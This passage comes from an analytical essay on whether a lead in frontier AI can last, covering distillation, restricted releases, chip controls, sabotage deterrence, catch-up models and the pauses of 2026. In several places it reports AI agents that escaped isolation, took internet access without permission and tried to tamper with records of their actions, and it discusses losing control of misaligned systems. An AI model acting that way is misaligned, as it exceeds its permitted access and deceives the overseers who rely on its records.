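The price of using a model can fall just as quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 at advertised prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6. Prices include profit margins, so the first comparison probably overstates the difference in cost. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a leader would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving.

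### The restricted releases of 2026

A leader can prevent distillation and imitation by not selling its best models, and in 2026 American companies began to do this. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models most capable of hacking. The companies said they were concerned about misuse, but the restriction also prevents distillation, because a rival has to query a model to distil it.

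In July of the same year, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and the other was a more capable model that it had not released.

The lag in hacking is six to seven months, longer than the lag on general benchmarks. This difference doesn't show that restriction works, because AISI had already measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, before these restrictions. A better test would be how long open-weight developers take to match Mythos Preview. At AISI's lag of four to seven months, they should do so between August and November 2026. If they take much longer, that would suggest that withholding the model had slowed them, though a shortage of chips could have the same effect.

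ORF Middle East argues that the restrictions have moved the frontier elsewhere, with Chinese companies now leading in open-weight releases. They do lead among models that anyone can download, which may be the only frontier that matters to a hospital or a small country. But this doesn't show that they have caught up with the restricted models.

Withholding a model is also less effective when a leader has close competitors. Suppose one company keeps its best model private for six months, while another, only a month behind, sells each model as soon as it is ready. Followers can distil the second company's model, which leaves them little more than a month further behind than if the first company had sold its own immediately. Secrecy therefore protects a developer's lead only if its nearest rivals are also secretive or are far behind. In the spring of 2026, four American companies were within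 four months of one another, so each had limited control over what followers could learn. A company far ahead of the others would have much more control.

### How recursive self-improvement would change this

If AI did most of the research, rivals would learn less by hiring the leader's employees. Few people would understand any particular discovery, and each of them would know a smaller share of the company's research.

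The discoveries would still exist in code, logs and messages between AI systems, which a thief could copy. The AI systems could also leak them. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. They were not passing secrets to a competitor, but a company that cannot confine its agents cannot be confident that they will not leak its discoveries.

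Chan and colleagues note that developers use their newest research systems internally first, and that outsiders might not see substantial automation. They also say the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. That gives governments a reason to care how long companies keep such systems to themselves.

Followers would have help from AI too. AI is best at tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score, and matching a published result is closer to that than original research is. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has already done something similar in security. Epoch gave it fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Reconstructing a training method from a finished model is much harder, because the follower would have no published code to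 start from. But as Whitfill pointed out, a follower could use the leader's best model for the job as long as the leader sold it.

Faster imitation might not be enough if the leader delays release. The table uses invented delays to show why. The lag is the time the leader keeps a model to itself plus the time a follower needs to copy it, and the gap is how far the frontier advances during the lag. The frontier rises by 14 points a year at first and then by 140.

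| Case | Time kept private | Time to copy | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 5 |
| Ten times the pace | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 47 |
| Ten times the pace, copying four times as fast | 2 months | Half a month | 2.5 months | 29 |
| The same, with immediate release | None | Half a month | Half a month | 6 |

For comparison, about 33 points separate the original GPT-4 from GPT-5.5 Pro, released three years later. In the third case, the follower copies four times as fast and its lag has shrunk, but most of the remaining gap comes from the two months when it has nothing to copy. Better AI can shorten the time a follower spends copying, at least until training time sets a limit, but only the leader, a competing leader or a thief can shorten the wait before copying starts.

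## Whether a temporary lead can be made permanent

A follower that stays six months behind the leader still reaches the same capabilities, six months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader must use those six months to stop the follower from catching up, or slow it enough to gain more time. The leader might not have much longer than six months, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

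Even with faster research, the leader would still have to build factories and robots. Tom Davidson estimates in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that once AI can do all the work people do, this kind of physical capital would double about once a year. At that rate, a six-month head start would give the leader only 1.4 times as much physical capital as a follower on the same path. If software doubled every month, the same head start would make the leader's software 64 times as good. The leader could therefore be far ahead in hacking while having only a small advantage in drones.

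### From better models to military superiority

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks this leaves out most of the steps between a marginal advantage in models and military domination (*The Race to What?*, 2026). Somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the drones to the war. The country with the best model may not have the most factories, and its advantage may disappear with the next release. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as being able to hack the other side's weapons in a way it cannot detect, counter or recover from.

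People who expect dominance reply that the leader would gain in every military field at once. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any single weapon. Amadori and colleagues list weapons that proponents expect, including coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and defences against nuclear missiles. They quote Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

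This supplies some of the steps Bauschard leaves out, but it also shows how long they could take. Suppose a rival has 600 missiles and the leader wants a thousand interceptors for each, or 600,000 in total. If the leader made 600 in the first year and doubled its output annually, it would need ten years. If it started at 50 a month and doubled its output monthly, it would need about 14 months, which is still twice the average Chinese lag.

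Cyberattacks need far less construction, and Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as a field where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also point out that digital defences could improve at the speed of AI. A follower a few months behind would have nearly the same tools for finding its own weaknesses, unless progress was fast enough to make those tools obsolete in that time. The victim of a successful attack can also repair its networks, so the leader would have to follow up quickly with something harder to reverse.

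Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to making a lead permanent by military means. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks or deliver warheads by other means.

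Stopping a rival's nuclear arsenal would require extreme reliability. If the rival has 600 warheads and the leader has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only 55 percent. A 95 percent chance of stopping them all requires better than 99.99 percent for each. These figures assume that each warhead is stopped or gets through independently of the others. In practice, one flaw in a shared command system could let the leader disable the whole arsenal, but one mistake by the leader could leave much of it working. The leader could not be sure which would happen until after it attacked. A much smaller lead might be enough against countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

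### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's own essay concerns a route that requires no attack. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output directly into more workers, who then produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would speed up as an economy became larger, though he acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration. In his simplest model, with no trade or copying, output after t years is:

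output = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. The table applies the formula to two blocs, with k chosen so that the larger one initially grows at 10 percent a year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67 percent |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
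| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

The larger bloc ends up with nearly all output, but the smaller one stays exactly five years behind. If output has a ceiling, the smaller bloc would catch up five years after the larger one reached it.

Davidson sees this problem and suggests that the leader could solve it by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. This is the clearest proposed way to make an economic lead permanent without a war. The leader would need enough industry in space to hold what it claimed, and its rivals would have to let this happen. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

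The leader would also have to start with more than half of world output, or the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 percent. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

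No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. For instance, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip machinery. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level, and argues that a leader whose economy doubled every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also cut trade gradually, or use the threat of cutting it off to negotiate terms that preserved its advantage.

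Davidson takes copying much more seriously. American companies would want to sell AI to the world, and most of the factories and workers that AI could put to use are outside the United States. An American system might direct German workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by competing companies, which would make the country poorer in the short run. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would do that.

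American policy currently favors the technology exports that Davidson's leader would have to restrict. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, discusses whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence" like the one that separated industrial countries from the rest. But it describes the administration as seeking supremacy through those exports.

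A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks he overestimates how much would leak, because no person would know the important secrets once AI did the research. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This secrecy would protect research methods better than products, since customers could still take a robot apart to see how it works.

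Davidson also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. It acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion when its monopoly ended. At Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year, it would have $1.7 trillion. He later added that a company might start with the much better AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, which would make faster doubling more plausible, but one month is still much shorter than one year.

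### Control of the chip supply

Chip controls can keep rivals behind for longer, which gives the leader time to use slower routes to a permanent lead. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Hendrycks and Khoja think these supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing chip controls. Slow construction helps the leader here, because a rival that loses access has to build its own chip industry, and Huawei is still years behind Nvidia.

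A ban on new chips would leave a rival with the chips it already has, and a software-driven intelligence explosion would need no new hardware. If more chips let the leader work 2.7 times as fast, the rival's lag could grow to almost two and a half years. In that time, physical capital that doubled annually would grow about fivefold. This would be a serious advantage, but the rival would still complete its own intelligence explosion unless the leader had used the time to stop it.

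The United States also cannot cut off the supply of advanced chips alone. It depends on ASML in the Netherlands and on factories in Taiwan, so its allies could refuse to cooperate, and China could attack the factories. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

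### Stopping rival projects

The most direct way to make a lead permanent is to stop everyone else's AI programme. Amadori and colleagues describe a leader doing this by force or threat after gaining military superiority. Aschenbrenner prefers a bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they agreed not to build competing systems. The bargain still relies on superiority, because the others would accept only if they were sure they had lost.

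A leader without that superiority could try to sabotage its rivals, and even a short lead might give it enough time. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers can restore a damaged model from a backup. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In exercises Abecassis took part in, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he had not seen sabotage, hacking or even military strikes halt AI development.

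Repeated delays might still give the leader enough time. Suppose the leader needs three years to build an unassailable position and the follower is six months behind. If each operation delays the follower by three months, the leader must succeed ten times to gain the other 30 months. Each success gives the follower more reason to protect its project or retaliate.

A ban would become harder to enforce over time. If the compute needed to match a known capability falls 16-fold a year, a project that requires 100,000 chips today would require about 400 in two years. At the slower threefold rate, it would require about 11,000. Secrecy would slow the fall, since part of it comes from copying. But to preserve its monopoly, a leader would need to keep finding smaller and smaller projects.

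### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had such a monopoly from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan. It also let the United States guarantee Western Europe's security while shrinking its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. But it did not force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

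American leaders tried to prevent the rise of a second nuclear power through an international agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was operating. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspection and abandon its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. The alternative was force, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell entertained the idea of a preventive strike during these years.

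A strike would probably not have worked at first. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. Even in 1948, a specialist team needed roughly two days to assemble each bomb, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 the Harmon report, an American military review, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by themselves bring surrender. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The Americans also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb.

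The monopoly therefore ended for four reasons, all of which have counterparts in AI. Production was slow, the design leaked, the leader misjudged how far behind its rival was, and the only sure way to stop the rival was a war that few Americans wanted. An AI leader might have brilliant weapon designs before it had many weapons, have its model stolen, and not know how good its rival's internal systems were. Its government might also refuse to use an advantage it had.

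The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly partly understates the advantage of an AI lead. Advanced AI could improve itself, which a bomb cannot do, and could speed up the kind of production that held the Americans back. It might also offer ways to disable a rival's project without killing anyone, which would make its owner more willing to act. But the comparison also overstates the advantage, because China and Russia can answer a nuclear attack in kind, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. An AI leader would also have less time to act. On present lags it would have months, compared with just over four years for the Americans.

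### Coalitions and threatened sabotage

Rivals would resist a leader's attempts to make its lead permanent. Countries that could not match it individually might pool their chips, trade with one another and withhold machinery or materials from the leader. The leader's partners would also have reason to be cautious. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first coalition. But he thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

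Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a more direct response, preventive sabotage. They expect states to use it against any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter the bid. Hendrycks has suggested a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a trigger for sabotage.

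That trigger is hard to see from outside. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a developer can automate its research gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues similarly in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can observe each other less well than the proposal assumes. Abecassis adds that the proposal is partly circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

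Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works with vague limits. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also say that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. The point about timing is reasonable if the rival detects the start of automated research. If the rival needs several months to be sure, the faster projections leave it little time to act.

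Critics also doubt that states would carry out the threat. A strike on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to nuclear war, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a war. Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that preventive strikes have been rare and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. For deterrence to work, each side must believe that superintelligence is close, that its rival believes this too, and that the rival would act on it.

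Abecassis and Zvi both object that sabotage would probably gain only a few months. That objection is strong if the purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but weaker if the purpose is to stop one country from dominating, because a follower six months behind can erase the lead by delaying the leader six months. But the leader can sabotage the follower in return, and if both lose the same amount of time, the lag is unchanged. Sabotage helps the follower only if the follower is better at it, or if the leader's larger and more visible data centres are easier targets.

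The threat could also start the war it is meant to prevent. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what governments believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. Bauschard makes the same point about China, which could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. A leader that announces its lead will soon be permanent therefore gives its rivals a reason to act while they still can. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race itself, and argue that agreed limits and inspections would reduce it.

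### Keeping control of the systems

Every route assumes that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. If a developer loses control of its systems, the advantage passes to the AI and the developer has no lead to keep. Amadori and colleagues see this as the point that divides the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine.

Recursive self-improvement makes the problem harder because people are less involved in designing each new system. Chan and colleagues warn that staff could lose the expertise needed to notice faults, and that a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from its developer's) could corrupt its successors. They report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. Bauschard sees Amodei's essay as inconsistent because it warns that autonomous AI might escape human control but treats the same technology as an obedient weapon when it belongs to China.

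Those who expect control to hold usually reply that control is a technical problem that enough effort can solve. Amadori and colleagues cite a project OpenAI announced in 2023 to solve the central difficulties of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and success uncertain, but said it was optimistic. It disbanded the team less than a year later. A better reply is that AI would also speed up safety research, so the leader's systems could help find ways to control their successors. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible, but nobody has yet worked out how to make AI oversee other AI reliably.

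Control could also partly fail. Analysts at RAND argue that firms or nations that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding the accidents and disruption it causes. A leader that rushed its systems into its power grid, banks and armed forces would be more exposed to such failures than a follower that had waited. The leader could lower the risk by testing each generation before using it to build the next, but every month of testing would shorten a lead that may be only a few months long.

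## How long a leader could pause before being overtaken

A leader can safely pause only for as long as its rival would need to catch up, so a claim about how long it can pause is also a claim about its lead. The leader could pause indefinitely if catching up were impossible, but could never pause if catching up were instant, in which case its lead would be worth very little. Someone can believe both that an AI lead will become permanent and that the leader cannot safely pause for even a month today, but only if they think rivals could catch up quickly now and will be unable to later.

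Gan calculates that if two countries are competing, the leader could pause for about a year before being overtaken. That figure depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader.

### Gan's catch-up formula

In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also absorbs the leader's advances, which closes a share δ (delta) of the capability gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower moves at a speed of a + δG. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. Starting from a gap of G₀, after t months it is:

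G = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, both were moving at a + δG₀, and the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives:

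catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower lags by six months and takes 12 months to catch up, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress before the halt.

The table shows this case through the year. It gives capability in months of progress at the leader's old pace, so the gap starts at 6.

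| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80 percent |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70 percent |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55 percent |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33 percent |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | None |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. The rest takes another six months because the follower has little left to copy and must rely on its own research, so it advances at a fifth of its former speed.

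In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. The model gives diffusion almost the same share, 81 percent, when it is fitted to the same lag and catch-up time.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader slows to a steady pace v instead of halting, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. If v is at least a, the follower never overtakes, because once level, it would have nothing to copy and its own research would be no faster than the leader's. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first.

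In the example, the threshold is a fifth of the leader's old pace. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its old pace, the follower would overtake it after about 16 months. If the leader slowed to half its old pace, the follower would never overtake it, but the gap would settle at 2.2 instead of 6. A leader that then had to halt completely would be caught in less than seven months instead of 12.

The threshold is even lower in Gan's full model. The leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, and could cut that to about 0.9 percent without ever losing the lead. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These thresholds are so low because the follower's own research is very slow, running at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability.

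For the same reason, a leader in this model could fall behind and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it stopped for 36 months while the follower kept going, the follower would be ahead for about two years. But the leader would restart with three years of extra chips, and the follower would no longer have anyone to copy, so the leader would still get there first, in month 39.6. Getting there first would matter little, though, if the follower had already used its two years ahead to settle the outcome.

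### How the answer changes with the inputs

Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals published in August 2026. The group put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, reasoning that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Both figures are judgments, and the 80 percent share for diffusion follows from them, so it is not independent evidence that copying matters that much.

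The next table uses Gan's formula to show the catch-up time, in months, for other lags and other shares.

| Follower's progress from diffusion | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11 |
| 80 percent | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 94 percent | 12 | 18 | 24 |

A leader could therefore pause for somewhere between four months and two years before being overtaken. Uncertainty about diffusion matters more than uncertainty about the lag, because outsiders can at least estimate the lag from public models.

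One way to check the diffusion share is to convert the follower's research speed into compute. In Gan's full model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower whose research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace does what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. Gan also tried stronger followers, keeping the lag at six months.

| Compute equivalent to the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time |
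|---|---|
| 1.7 percent | 12 months |
| 7 percent | 9.1 months |
| 18 percent | 7.6 months |
| 50 percent | 6 months |
| 100 percent | 4.4 months |

The last figure is shorter than the lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, so catching up would take it about eight months. An estimate of a year is therefore too long unless Chinese developers get much less research out of each chip, or American companies have a bigger compute advantage than the national totals suggest.

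ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute also estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of that lead by distilling American models. If the United States halted, a Chinese lab that could not use distillation would need about 13 months to catch up. In practice it could still learn from existing American models, so 13 months is closer to a maximum. The institute had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with it.

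Without copying, the follower in Gan's account would fall further behind every month, while the follower in the institute's account would stay 13 months behind. But the two accounts give similar estimates of how long the leader could pause, and together with the compute check they suggest that the United States could stop for roughly eight to 13 months before China caught up.

The leader could pause for longer if it made itself harder to copy. Halving the diffusion rate raises Gan's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The AI Futures Project says that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it, slowing down to improve security might even lengthen the lead.

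### When both countries pause

An agreement with the follower could make a much longer pause possible, but each side would have less and less time to respond if the other cheated. In Gan's example, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but only 8.6 months if it broke it after one year and 5.74 after two. By then its research would run four times as fast as at the start. Doubling the length of the takeoff, from 18 months to 36, barely changes this result.

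Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each prefers a mutual pause to a race but would do best by advancing secretly while the other waits. With the payoffs Gan chose, monitoring can deter this if it has a one-in-three chance of detecting the cheat before it catches up. But as catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, which costs more. In his main example, after 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement.

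Those dates depend on invented values for survival, control and the cost of monitoring. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on chips accumulating during the pause. An agreement between near equals would be harder still. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

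The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have to last far longer than 18.9 months. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and developers may train models only in audited data centres. The group recognises that idle chips could produce a very fast takeoff if the deal collapsed, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he partly regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American rules should probably come first, because they would make a deal more likely.

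### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a slowdown rather than a halt. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that the United States could keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown.

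He had been more pessimistic in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down was "absolutely correct". He still accepts a version of that argument. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants to make that lead "as large as possible" by withholding chips and stopping unauthorised distillation.

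Gan's simple formula suggests that the first extra year is feasible. A leader that ran at half its old pace for two years would make one year's progress, and so gain a year. The gap would fall from 6 to 2.4 if diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, and to 0.8 if it supplies 50 percent. Gaining a second year the same way would leave a gap of 2.2 at 80 percent and almost nothing at 50 percent. But a two-year halt would lose the lead in nearly every case in the table of lags and diffusion shares.

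The safety benefit of the extra time is even less certain. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's project continues and remains dangerous, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

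How much a one-month pause sets the leader back in the long run depends on diffusion. In the 80 percent example, the pause shrinks the gap from 6 months to about 5.1. When the leader resumes its old pace, the follower has less to copy and moves at only 88 percent of that pace, so the gap widens again. The leader recovers half the lost ground in about five months. Without diffusion, the loss would be permanent. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest if Chinese developers could keep pace without American help, or if the race would end before the leader could recover.

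Other writers think the lead is large enough that the leader could give up some of it and stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years and argues that safety rules would have too little effect to matter. It appeared in November 2025, ten months before Amodei's essay, so it does not assess his proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its dominance by pacing.

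ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways of slowing down. Limiting compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for testing might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese labs would also have to wait for new models to learn from. If distillation and similar methods put China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, a six-month delay in release would remove most of that benefit. Holding models back works only if every leading American company does it.

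Bauschard objects that Amodei never says which capabilities the lead covers, how large it is or how long it would last. Gan's model has a similar weakness because it puts all capabilities on one scale. A follower might catch up in programming, where copying is easy, long before it did in weapons design. China may also refuse to take part in the last step. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

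Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The article also reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

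Gan tested a rule of this kind, under which researchers must use older models, and found that it can backfire. The leader stays ahead, but at the closest point the follower is only 3.9 months behind, compared with 9.9 months in an unrestricted race. The chance of catastrophe rises from 80 percent to 87 percent, because the rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when its AI is most dangerous and the follower can close the gap. The result may not hold for a wait as short as Amodei's. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months.

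### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed or paused some of their work in 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused more training after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access.

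Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's equations describe countries, but they give a rough idea of what six weeks means for a company. If a company two months ahead halted completely, a rival with equal compute that copied nothing would catch up in about 1.8 months, and six weeks is most of that time. If China needed 12 months to catch up, six weeks would be little more than a tenth of the time. However, Anthropic did not halt completely, and its researchers could keep improving their methods while one training run was delayed.

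There is no clear evidence yet that rivals gained from these pauses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index. But Anthropic's delay began only in November, and Google and Moonshot must have done most of the training for these models earlier. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. OpenAI's pauses came early enough to have helped Google, but the release dates don't show that Google would have been further behind without them.

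The clearest claim of a loss comes from Amodei, who said, according to Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by delaying the general release of its Mythos models. He has an interest in presenting his company as willing to make sacrifices, and he was describing a lead over other American developers, not over China. The effect of the training delay will be visible only when the next Claude appears in 2027. Even then it will be hard to isolate, because half the models that have led Epoch AI's index since early 2024 stayed on top for about seven weeks or less.

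## How strategy should treat the extreme case

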